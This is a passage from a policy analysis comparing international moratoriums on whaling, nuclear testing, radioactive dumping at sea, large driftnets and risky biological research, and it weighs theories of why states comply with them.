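| 2018 | 454 | 640 | 152 | 0 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 581 | 0 | 148 | 270 | 999 |

(The IWC counts each Antarctic season under the year in which it began.)

These figures also come from the whaling governments, but they are probably much more reliable than the old ones. A country that hunts lawfully under an objection or a permit has little to gain by underreporting its catch. These legal exemptions weakened the moratorium, but they may also have made catch records more accurate.

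Catches fell by 95% between 1986 and 1988, then rose more than fivefold to a peak in 2005. Norway's return to commercial whaling accounts for about 40% of that rise, and the growth of research whaling accounts for the rest. Catches have roughly halved since 2005. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024 despite the moratorium, according to the EIA (2024), a British campaign group that opposes whaling. At the 1986 rate, though, whalers would have killed that many in about seven years.

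### What brought the catches down

Overhunting explains much of the decline in catches before 1982. By the 1979/80 season, the IWC's Southern Hemisphere limits for baleen whales (the filter-feeding group that includes the blue whale) allowed 8,102 minkes and 264 Bryde's whales, according to the US Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties. Minkes made up 97% of the permitted catch because whalers had already depleted the larger species. So few blue whales were left that catches of them would have fallen whatever the rules permitted.

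The next drop, however, was sudden. The Soviet and Japanese fleets reported taking 4,969 minkes in the Southern Hemisphere in the 1986/87 season, and a year later they took 273. Depletion can't explain that, because hundreds of thousands of minkes remained there in the late 1980s, and demand for whale meat didn't fall by 95% in a year either. The timing fits the moratorium and the American threats much better.

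The effect of the rule is harder to separate from the effect of the threats. Japan gave up its exemption only under American pressure, so the 1982 vote would not have stopped it without the sanctions law. But American officials also needed the vote, because a demand to meet a standard that most IWC members had approved was easier to defend than one based only on American dislike of whaling. The Soviet Union, which took nearly half of the 1986 catch, might well have stopped by the early 1990s under any rules, since its whaling fleet was ageing and the state itself had only a few years left.

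Demand matters more for the years since. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026), a short report by an American public radio station, puts whale-meat consumption in Japan at around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s and roughly 5,000 tons now. Those figures alone don't prove that people lost their taste for it, because less whale meat was available. But Japan has been free to hunt commercially in its own waters since 2019, and catches haven't surged. It took 306 whales in the North Pacific in 2018, its last full year of research whaling, and 270 in 2022. It has set a limit of 412 for 2026.

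Norway offers another test because the zero limits have never bound it. Its quota for 2026 is 1,400 minkes, but its whalers usually take far fewer. The largest Norwegian catch the IWC lists since the moratorium was 736, in 2014. This suggests that the market now limits Norwegian whaling more than any international rule does, though some of the weak demand is an effect of the moratorium. Since the 1980s CITES, the main treaty on wildlife trade, has banned most international trade in whale products, partly in support of the IWC, so Norwegian whalers can export only to the few places that don't apply the ban.

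Subsidies have probably kept catches from falling further. Norway's government has supported its whalers financially, according to Statista, a data company, and Japan's research hunts also relied on public money. Governments that pay for an unprofitable hunt usually have reasons other than meat, such as protecting jobs in coastal towns or not wanting to give in to foreigners. The campaign against whaling may have strengthened that last motive and so sustained a hunt that would otherwise have gone bankrupt, though nobody can check this.

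So Herzog and Parson are right that falling demand would have reduced whaling anyway, but probably not as early as 1988. The moratorium and the sanctions behind it saved the most whales in their first decade or so. If the IWC lifted the zero catch limits now, catches might rise, especially if Japan decided to pay for a return to the Antarctic, but they seem very unlikely to reach 1970s levels again.

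### Iceland's planned ban

Icelandic whalers did not hunt in 2024 or 2025, partly because weak demand had made whaling unprofitable, but a ship sailed again in June 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The government's marine research institute had advised a limit of 150 fin whales for the season, 28% below its advice for 2018 to 2025. By 9 September the whalers had killed 80, according to a campaign group that tracks the hunt.

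That same day the government announced that it would submit its bill for a permanent ban in February 2027. In June the press had expected the bill in the autumn, so it has already slipped by some months. The government has a majority in parliament, and *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a spokeswoman for the campaign group Humane World for Animals who sees considerable public support. But in 2024 an interim government gave the country's last whaling company a five-year licence, which would still be valid when the bill reached parliament.

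The case for the ban rests heavily on cruelty. Icelandic authorities have found that some harpooned whales take up to two hours to die. If the bill passes, Icelandic police and courts could enforce it against the company directly, which the IWC has never been able to do. But Iceland's reservation to the moratorium would remain unless the government also withdrew it. If it did remain, a later parliament could repeal the ban and reopen the hunt without approval from abroad.

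## Moratoriums that lasted: nuclear tests, radioactive waste, driftnets and gene splicing

The whaling moratorium is legally binding, yet whalers have killed tens of thousands of whales since it began. Four other moratoriums were not legally binding when they began. In three cases, the activity then stopped almost entirely, and safety rules replaced the fourth moratorium within months, as planned.

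### The test pause that collapsed

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom tested hundreds of nuclear weapons in the open air, which led to calls around the world for a ban. When the three governments began negotiating one in 1958, each announced a temporary halt, as Herzog and Parson describe. The halts were political rather than legal commitments and applied only to those three countries.

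The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. By then the talks had stalled, the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin, and France, which had never promised to stop testing, had exploded its first bomb. President Eisenhower had also announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, although it did not start testing again at that point. The United States resumed within two weeks of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests before the end of 1961, including the most powerful bomb ever exploded. In 1962 the two countries carried out 175 tests, more than the whole world had in any year before the pause.

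The tests were impossible to miss, but the Soviet Union had probably spent months preparing for them while diplomats were still negotiating. In his RSIS commentary, Cleobury raises the same worry about present-day pauses, that a government can observe a moratorium while secretly preparing to end it. The only penalty the Soviet Union faced was that the United States resumed testing too.

Herzog and Parson think the pause still helped the three governments agree on the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, because it showed that stopping was practical. It may have, but the Cuban missile crisis and the fallout from the new tests gave the governments stronger reasons to agree. The treaty bans tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where the superpowers kept testing for almost thirty more years.

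### The pauses since 1991

The current pauses in nuclear testing began with protests inside the Soviet Union, where a 1989 test had leaked radiation. In 1991 the government closed its main test site, in what is now Kazakhstan, and announced a moratorium. France followed in 1992, and the US Congress suspended American tests later that year. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop too. China kept testing until July 1996, a few weeks before the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty banning all tests, although Cleobury writes that all five established nuclear powers had paused before the talks on that treaty.

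That treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, still isn't in force. It has 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. Nine of the 44 are still holding it up: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Countries that sign a treaty are supposed to avoid defeating its purpose before they ratify it, but lawyers disagree about how long that duty lasts, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed this one.

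Even so, the world has seen fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, after more than 2,000 in the previous fifty years. These are the Arms Control Association's counts:

| Country | Tests | Last known test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1998 |
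| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 |

The penalties for testing have varied widely. France broke its own moratorium in 1995, met protests and boycotts of its wine, and stopped after six tests instead of the planned eight. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and the United States imposed economic sanctions but lifted most of them within four years. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea that bind every UN member, but North Korea tested five more times. These penalties may have deterred other countries, but they didn't stop those that thought they needed to test.

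### Seeing a small test

The treaty's organisation has built most of its monitoring network even though the treaty has not taken effect. Its stations pick up shock waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and collect radioactive particles. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, says the network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The United States dropped an untested design on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six bombs without any confirmed test, so Floyd goes too far when he also claims that any state developing a nuclear weapon would need to test it and that everyone would then know.

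Very small tests are harder to detect, particularly if a country muffles the shock by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt formation, the cavity made the seismic signal about seventy times weaker. With that reduction, a test equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT would look like one of about 14 tons. On-site inspections might settle a suspicion, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

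On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives under the Nevada desert to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). An agency official said the team had prepared a very large cavity about 300 metres down (Türkiye Gazetesi, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to allegations that China secretly conducts nuclear tests this way.

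Governments also disagree about what counts as a test, a disagreement that better sensors can't settle. The treaty forbids any nuclear explosion but doesn't define one. Russia has said that its low-yield experiments comply, but Herzog and Parson say many people dispute this.

### Where testing stands in late 2026

In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to begin nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary didn't clarify it. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Defense Department, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion.

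Trump also accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. Russia said it would resume testing only if the United States did so first. In November 2026, according to Comănescu (2026) in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, the senior Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov urged the nuclear powers to keep strictly to their voluntary moratoriums and promised proportionate countermeasures if anyone tested. He thought it too optimistic to rule out new tests.

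Four days later Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. So the pauses in testing are still voluntary, much as they were in 1992, but the governments trust each other less. No country has openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2017.

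The countries that tested most have lost little by stopping. The United States can check its weapons with computer models built on data from more than a thousand explosions. In *Experts*, a report for Defense News, Losey (2025) writes that experts agreed other countries would resume full tests if the United States did, which would give them a chance to catch up. China, which has run 45 tests, would probably learn more from another one than the United States would. The long pause therefore shows that established nuclear powers can give up tests they no longer badly need, but it is much weaker evidence that a country will hold back from tests it needs to build a weapon it doesn't yet have.

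### Radioactive waste at sea

Dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea also had a substitute, since countries could treat or store the waste on land at greater expense. The London Convention of 1972, a treaty on dumping at sea, banned the dumping of highly radioactive waste such as spent reactor fuel but allowed low-level waste, which most scientists thought posed little risk. Greenpeace began a campaign against all radioactive dumping in 1978, and Spain, the Nordic countries and several Pacific island states later supported it. In 1983 the Convention's members adopted a voluntary suspension until experts had assessed the risks.

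The suspension required no change from the United States, which had stopped dumping in 1970 because other methods were cheaper. Britain intended to continue, but its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste, and without crews the government had to cancel the 1983 shipment. The sailors could force a cancellation that the Convention could not, because the waste had to travel on ships they worked on. Herzog and Parson include Britain among the countries that kept dumping during the moratorium, but its last deep-sea disposal was in 1982.

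Nobody could put the same pressure on the Soviet Union, which went on dumping in secret. The Convention had no inspectors, and its members learned the extent of the dumping only when the Russian government published a report in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet navy had even sunk a submarine with nuclear fuel still in its reactors. This broke the binding ban of 1972 as well as the spirit of the voluntary one, so making a ban legally binding had made no difference without monitoring.

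In October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons of radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan. When Greenpeace accused it of breaking international law, Russia's environment minister replied that the Convention didn't prohibit such dumping, that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it. He was right about the law, but his reply gave every other member a good reason to change it.

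The following month the members voted to make the ban binding. Five abstained (Belgium, Britain, China, France and Russia) and none voted against. Japan had earlier wanted to resume dumping in the Pacific, but now supported the ban, as did the United States. Sustained political pressure ended the dumping, since the scientific evidence had barely changed. After six years, an expert panel had found no evidence of significant harm, but it also made enough general statements about protecting the sea for both sides to quote. Greenpeace had predicted in 1983 that an assessment would not change the minds of states determined to dump, and had said that its own objections were partly moral.

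Russia at first said it would continue dumping, and used its right not to accept the amendment. It changed its plans when Japan promised to help pay for a treatment plant in the Russian Far East, and it formally accepted the ban in 2005. The money probably worked because the Russian navy was dumping liquid waste for lack of storage and treatment capacity, which a fine would not have provided.

The case offers little evidence about activities that are hard to replace. Britain, France and Japan argued that the ban was a needless concession to public fear but kept to it, which is easier when compliance costs only money. The ban also covers only dumping from ships, not discharges through pipes from land, so the reprocessing plants at Sellafield in England and La Hague in France could continue releasing liquid waste into the sea. Since 2023 Japan has discharged treated water from the wrecked Fukushima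 power plant through an undersea tunnel, over China's objections.

### Driftnets and the value of a penalty

The radioactive waste ban began as a voluntary suspension and became a treaty rule. The moratorium on large driftnets is still only a General Assembly resolution, but it has had far more effect than the Assembly's votes on the death penalty.

A driftnet hangs in the water like a curtain and catches whatever swims into it. By the late 1980s, several hundred ships from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were setting nets of up to about 50 kilometres each in the North Pacific, mostly for squid. The nets also drowned dolphins, seabirds and turtles. American fishermen also suspected the fleets of taking salmon that would otherwise have returned to American rivers.

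In December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 46/215 without a vote. It called on countries to halve fishing with large driftnets on the high seas by the middle of 1992 and to have a complete moratorium in place by the end of that year. It set no date for lifting the moratorium. Like the resolutions on executions, it created no legal duty.

The United States added the penalty. It could already threaten import bans under the Pelly Amendment, the law it had used against whaling states. In November 1992 Congress passed a second law aimed specifically at driftnets, which works in stages:

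1. The government identifies a country whose nationals or ships use driftnets longer than 2.5 kilometres on the high seas.
2. The country's large driftnet ships lose the use of American ports.
3. The President opens talks with its government to end the fishing.
4. If the talks fail within ninety days, he must ban imports of the country's fish, fish products and sport-fishing equipment.

Japan announced in November 1991, before the Assembly adopted the resolution, that it would stop driftnet fishing. Its fleet and those of South Korea and Taiwan had left the fishery by roughly the deadline. Taiwan's compliance suggests that trade pressure mattered, because Taiwan has no seat in the UN and so had no vote on the resolution, but it exported a great deal to the United States.

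The European Community set a binding rule for its own boats in 1992, limiting driftnets to 2.5 kilometres, and from 2002 the European Union banned them altogether for tuna, swordfish and a list of other species. Compliance was poor in Italy, where hundreds of boats fished for swordfish. The American government was reluctant to act against an ally, but the Humane Society sued, and in 1996 a US trade court ordered the Secretary of Commerce to identify Italy under the 1992 US law, a step that could lead to an import ban. (In the whaling case ten years earlier, the Supreme Court had left the Secretary much more discretion.) Italy avoided the ban by promising to convert its fleet. The United States had to identify it again in 1999, and in 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that Italy had still not properly controlled its driftnets. Italy took most of two decades to get this fishing under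 control, even though it was wealthy and faced both European and American penalties.

Detection has depended on who patrols. Ships hauling kilometres of net are easy to see from an aircraft, and several coast guards look for them in the North Pacific. China lets its fisheries officers travel on American cutters so that they can act against Chinese ships. In 2018 one of these patrols caught a Chinese vessel, the *Run Da*, with a driftnet about nine kilometres long and some 80 tons of salmon on board. The Indian Ocean has far fewer patrols. In 2021 Greenpeace found seven boats there with more than 30 kilometres of driftnet between them.

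The resolution set a standard that nobody had voted against, and American law gave governments a reason to meet it. Either would probably have worked less well alone. An American demand without the resolution would have looked like protection for American salmon fishermen, which it partly was. With only a resolution, at least the fleets that were making money would have kept fishing, just as some countries kept executing people despite calls to stop.

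The driftnet moratorium was still fairly easy to enforce. Only a few governments had to stop a few hundred ships, the ships could catch squid with lights and hooks instead, and all three fleets came from places that depended on the American market. The United States, which enforced the moratorium, gave up very little because it had no comparable fleet on the high seas. It did have a driftnet fishery for swordfish off California, with nets shorter than 2.5 kilometres. In 2020 Congress voted to phase out that fishery, but President Trump vetoed the bill, and the phase-out became law only in December 2022.

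### The gene-splicing pause

In July 1974 a committee of about a dozen eminent scientists, reporting to the US National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have put the DNA of animal viruses into bacteria. No government backed the request. Researchers had recently learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what would happen if an altered microbe escaped.

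The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the dangers or found ways to contain them. Its immediate purpose was to allow time for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class with safety measures. They agreed to resume the work under those measures, except for experiments with the most dangerous organisms or large volumes of culture, though a minority thought resuming it was reckless.

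In 1976, safety guidelines from the main funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), replaced the scientists' agreement. They covered the research the NIH paid for. The NIH chose guidelines over binding regulations so that it could issue them quickly and change them later. All the other federal research agencies adopted them, and so did most private biotechnology companies, which hoped to avoid the stricter laws Congress was considering. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than feared.

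A scientist who broke the 1974 pause would have lost his reputation, because the field was small enough for everyone to know who was doing what. Under the guidelines, violators could lose money. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel without the approvals he needed, and he lost some of his federal grants.

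No open laboratory is known to have broken the pause. Herzog and Parson go further and report that researchers observed it universally, but much of their evidence comes from Paul Berg, who chaired the committee that proposed it, and nobody inspected any laboratories. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government was also setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering for biological weapons. It isn't known whether its scientists did any of the deferred experiments during the pause, but they would hardly have published them.

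The scientists gave up very little by waiting. They deferred two types of experiment for about seven months, when commercial products were still years away, and they could expect to write much of the safety rules themselves. Research could also settle the question they needed to answer without taking the risk involved, for example by breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They largely left aside the possibility that someone would deliberately misuse the technique.

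### The pause on risky virus research

Influenza researchers tried to repeat this success in 2012 and failed. Teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. This was a form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. Many people feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic, or that someone might use it as a weapon.

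Thirty-nine leading flu researchers announced a sixty-day halt in January 2012 and later extended it indefinitely. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work, which suggests they had already decided it should continue. A year later they declared the pause over in countries that had approved guidelines, although the United States had not finished its own. According to Herzog and Parson, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and critic of the work, complained that many colleagues had used the time for "an academic exercise of self-justification".

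In 2014 several accidents at American government laboratories revived the controversy, and in October the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause was to end when the government adopted a new federal policy. It directly affected about two dozen projects, but the NIH soon exempted roughly half of them after researchers argued that it was hampering work on vaccines and on the MERS outbreak. The administration asked private laboratories to join the pause but did not require them to.

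A government that pays for research can stop it quickly, but it still relies heavily on the researchers to tell it what they are doing. The NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, continue work on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, on condition that it stop and report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. In January 2025, long after the experiment, the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

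The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals was ready. Unlike the gene-splicing guidelines, this procedure did not end the argument. Critics thought it was too permissive, and the Covid pandemic made the subject far more political. The government issued a stricter policy in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for what he called dangerous gain-of-function research until his officials wrote a replacement policy.

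The federal policy released in July 2026 forbids federal funding for research that seeks certain outcomes, such as making a microbe more harmful or more transmissible, or that runs a substantial risk of producing them, if the consequences for society could be serious. Borderline projects can still get money after a review that includes an independent body. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The policy also requires federally funded institutions to monitor some research they fund from other sources, which goes well beyond the 2014 request.

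In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson is pleased that the rules cover the kind of bird-flu experiment that began the dispute. He also welcomes case-by-case oversight, since no list could anticipate everything biologists might try. But even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

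Fourteen years after the first pause, American scientists and officials still disagree about which experiments to stop, partly because they can't test the danger as safely as the biologists of 1974 could. To find out whether a bird flu virus can evolve to spread between mammals, a laboratory has to make one that does, and suspending the work can't withdraw a method the laboratory has already published. The United States can refuse to pay for an experiment abroad, but a laboratory funded by a foreign government can carry on.

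## Why some moratoriums hold: incentives, enforcement authority and rival explanations

The United States and Russia have kept to voluntary pauses in nuclear testing for more than thirty years, while Japan found a way around the binding whaling moratorium almost as soon as it took effect. Legal force therefore explains only part of why some moratoriums hold. The first thing to consider is what a government would gain and lose by breaking one.

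### What a government weighs

Suppose a government is deciding whether to resume an activity that it has suspended. If it thinks only of its own interests, it will keep to the moratorium as long as

*G* ≤ *p* × *P* + *L*

Here *G* is the government's gain from defection, *p* is the chance that others detect it, *P* is the penalty they would impose, and *L* is what the government expects to lose if other states resume the activity too. A penalty counts only if the government believes others would impose it, so a sanction that nobody has ever used adds little to *P*.

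The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Cheap restraint | Costly restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from defection (*G*) | 10 | 200 |
| Chance of detection (*p*) | 50% | 50% |
| Penalty (*P*) | 10 | 10 |
| Loss if others resume (*L*) | 6 | 6 |
| Expected cost of defection (*p* × *P* + *L*) | 11 | 11 |
| Result | Holds | Fails |

In the costly case, inspectors who caught every breach would raise the expected cost of defection only from 11 to 16, because the penalty is small. With detection at 50%, the penalty would have to reach 388 to deter defection, compared with 8 in the cheap case. The gain from defection is twenty times larger than in the cheap case, but the penalty needed is almost fifty times larger because the fear of others resuming offsets a much smaller share of the gain.

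A restraint that requires a large sacrifice can hold without a heavy penalty if *L*, the loss when others resume, is large. If the government expected to lose 195 when others resumed, its losses from defecting would equal its gain, so it would have no reason to defect. Rivals in an arms race can be in this position, because each may fear the other's weapons more than it wants its own.

For executions, *P* and *L* are both close to zero. Iran loses nothing if Saudi Arabia executes more people, and the UN General Assembly can't penalize either country, so even a slight political benefit can keep executions going. The Council of Europe raised *P* for Ukraine by threatening to exclude its delegation.

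In 1961 the only deterrent to Soviet nuclear tests was *L*, the prospect of new American tests, and Soviet leaders evidently thought the benefits of testing outweighed it.

Detection was the weak part of enforcement when Soviet fleets hid their whale catches and the Soviet navy secretly dumped radioactive waste. Detection is easier under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where inspectors make routine and special visits, as the political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes in a comparison of how treaties gather information. By the 1990s Japan and Norway were hunting whales openly, and the weak part was the penalty. The American threat to Japan's fishing rights had been a strong enough deterrent for only a few years.

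In the North Pacific, coast guards could spot driftnets and the United States could close its market to the offenders' fish, so the chance of detection (*p*) and the penalty (*P*) were both high. The gene-splicing pause needed little detection or punishment, because scientists had little to gain by starting seven months early. Gene drives are not under a moratorium, so nobody has yet had to decide whether to break one. If there were one, the threat of a penalty would have to prevent the first release.

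### What good compliance proves

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments don't keep recalculating whether to comply. Analysis takes time and staff, so officials normally follow an existing rule unless someone makes a strong case against it. The rule is also likely to suit their government, which helped negotiate it and could have refused to sign. And officials, like other people, generally feel they ought to obey the law.

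A legal promise can also make defection less attractive, even if the treaty contains no penalties. The two lawyers argue that if the Soviet Union had built a nationwide missile-defence system with no treaty in place, the United States would have made a limited response. Building one in breach of the 1972 treaty on such systems, they argue, would have provoked widespread hostility and put cooperation at risk for a long time.

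On this view, few breaches are deliberate. A treaty's wording may be unclear, a government may lack the means to do what it promised, or the change may take longer than planned. By 1991, only about half the members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had fully reported their use of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help, so punishing them would have achieved nothing. Chayes and Chayes recommend looking beyond sanctions because they consider them costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They compare treaties to speed limits, which American police enforce loosely without people concluding that the law has failed.

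Weak capacity is a better excuse for failing to act than for failing to stop. As Chayes and Chayes acknowledge, any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Any state can also refrain from executing people. Capacity matters more when a government has to control private citizens, as Italy did with its driftnet boats, or has no alternative to the banned practice, as Russia found with its navy's liquid waste.

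This explanation has limits even outside moratoriums. Some European countries missed their targets under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, although the text was clear and they had enough time. Governments with more political capacity did no better than the rest.

Governments sometimes exploit unclear wording on purpose. Japan did this for three decades with the whaling convention's open-ended research exemption. Chayes and Chayes describe a similar manoeuvre in trade, where the rules prohibited import quotas, so American lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. In both cases the governments understood the rule well enough to design something that arguably fell outside it.

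Governments comply with most treaties, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that this proves little. They imagine a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals has done any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in one that has made no cuts. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But her district's orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may comply with most treaties because they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

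The three political scientists therefore ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Their example is two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit as the cuts get larger. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs again for a time. Sustaining a 5% cut requires the threat of a punishment lasting two periods, and even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but they show that an agreement can require larger cuts than the threat of punishment can sustain.

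The penalty only has to be at least as large as the cheat's gain, even if the harm done to others was greater. A single country can impose it without an international body. Downs and colleagues cite the American fishing sanctions used against whaling states as an example.

Their evidence that most treaties are shallow comes mainly from arms control. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of land-based long-range missile launchers, at a time when the United States was building none. Their 1979 agreement would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. By contrast, when governments agreed on stricter trade rules in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a country to block retaliation against its own violations.

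Downs and colleagues also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as an ambitious agreement that its parties violated. They point to two American aircraft carriers that weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and to the Japanese battleship *Yamato*. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the US Navy justified the extra weight by a clause on protection against air and submarine attack, and Japan began building the *Yamato* in 1937, after it had left the treaty. The treaty also included a ten-year pause in building new battleships, with a few agreed exceptions. The parties largely kept to this pause, and any new battleship would have been hard to hide during construction.

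Oil tankers are better evidence. From the 1950s, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but many crews ignored them, and discharges ran at several times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, but the new rule was also far easier to check. Inspectors can't watch every ship at sea, but they can look at a tank in port, so regulating equipment instead of discharges made both detection and punishment possible.

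Both sides can cite the Montreal Protocol as it later developed. Downs and colleagues dismissed the original agreement as shallow because most of the emissions cuts had come before governments ratified it. But in 1990 its members agreed to phase out the main chemicals completely. They paid developing countries' extra costs, as Chayes and Chayes would advise, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

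For moratoriums, Downs and colleagues have the stronger case. The pause with the best compliance, on gene splicing, required very little of scientists. Where states had to give up something they wanted, as with Japanese whaling in the 1980s and driftnet fishing, they stopped under threat of a penalty. The Soviet whaling and dumping were deliberate and secret, so clearer wording wouldn't have prevented them.

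The secrecy also casts doubt on how well states comply, because an undetected breach counts as compliance in the statistics. Chayes and Chayes wrote in a footnote that whaling states had "complied fully" with their quotas, but the hidden Soviet catches disprove this.

### Agreements without an outside enforcer

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental agreement between states. States can refuse to join, and members can leave. When everyone else cooperates, a state may do best by staying out and enjoying the benefits, so the agreement lasts only if each member is better off inside than outside.

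A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows why this is difficult. Suppose a country loses 10 by suspending an activity, and every country, including the one suspending, gains 3 from each suspension. A country that stops alone has a net loss of 7. Three that stop together each lose 1, while four each gain 2. A group of four is stable because if one left, the other three would have no reason to continue the suspension, and the leaver would lose its gain. A group of five is unstable because a member that leaves still gets 12 from the other four, compared with 5 as a member.

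If only five countries can carry out the activity, the stable group has four members and achieves 80% of the benefit that all five could achieve together. If twenty countries can, the stable group still has four members but achieves only 20% of the benefit of full cooperation. In Barrett's own models, which are more elaborate, agreements can likewise do little when many countries share the resource.

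Some moratoriums would work less well than this example suggests. If four countries stop whaling, they save some whales whatever the others do. But if four countries refrain from releasing a gene drive and a fifth releases one, their restraint may achieve almost nothing.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, because states can avoid penalties that apply only to members by staying out. Trade restrictions might deal with both problems, but he warns that other countries may doubt that severe restrictions would be imposed, or may not accept them as legitimate. The threat of whaling sanctions became doubtful in this way once the United States had certified several countries without imposing any. Barrett recommends splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements,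 which would let negotiators use a penalty only where it would work.

### The cases compared

The entries for gain in this table are rough judgements, and "actors" means those able to carry on with the activity.

| Case | Binding? | Exits | Visibility of breaches | Actors | Gain from defection | Who could impose costs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions, since 2007 | No | None needed | High in many states, low in China | Every state | Political | European institutions, on states that want to join | States that want to execute people still do |
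| Gene-drive releases | No moratorium agreed | None needed | Uncertain | A few laboratories and their governments | None yet, possibly large | Each government at home | No known release |
| Commercial whaling, since 1986 | Yes, but not on objectors | Objection, permits, reservation, leaving | High | About eight states in 1982 | Small and shrinking | The United States, briefly | Catches far lower, but three states still hunt |
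| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | No | Free to resume | High | Four states | Large | Rivals, by resuming | Collapsed |
| Nuclear tests, since the 1990s | No | Free to resume | High, except for very small tests | Nine nuclear-armed states | Small for the oldest powers, large for new ones | Rivals, by resuming, and states that impose sanctions | Fewer than a dozen tests since 1996 |
| Radioactive dumping, since 1983 | Only after a 1993 vote | Refusing the amendment | Low | Several states with nuclear industries or navies | Small | A seafarers' union in Britain | Ended |
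| Large driftnets, since 1992 | Not internationally | None needed | High in the North Pacific, low in the Indian Ocean | Three main fleets | Moderate | The United States | Main fleets stopped, some illegal fishing |
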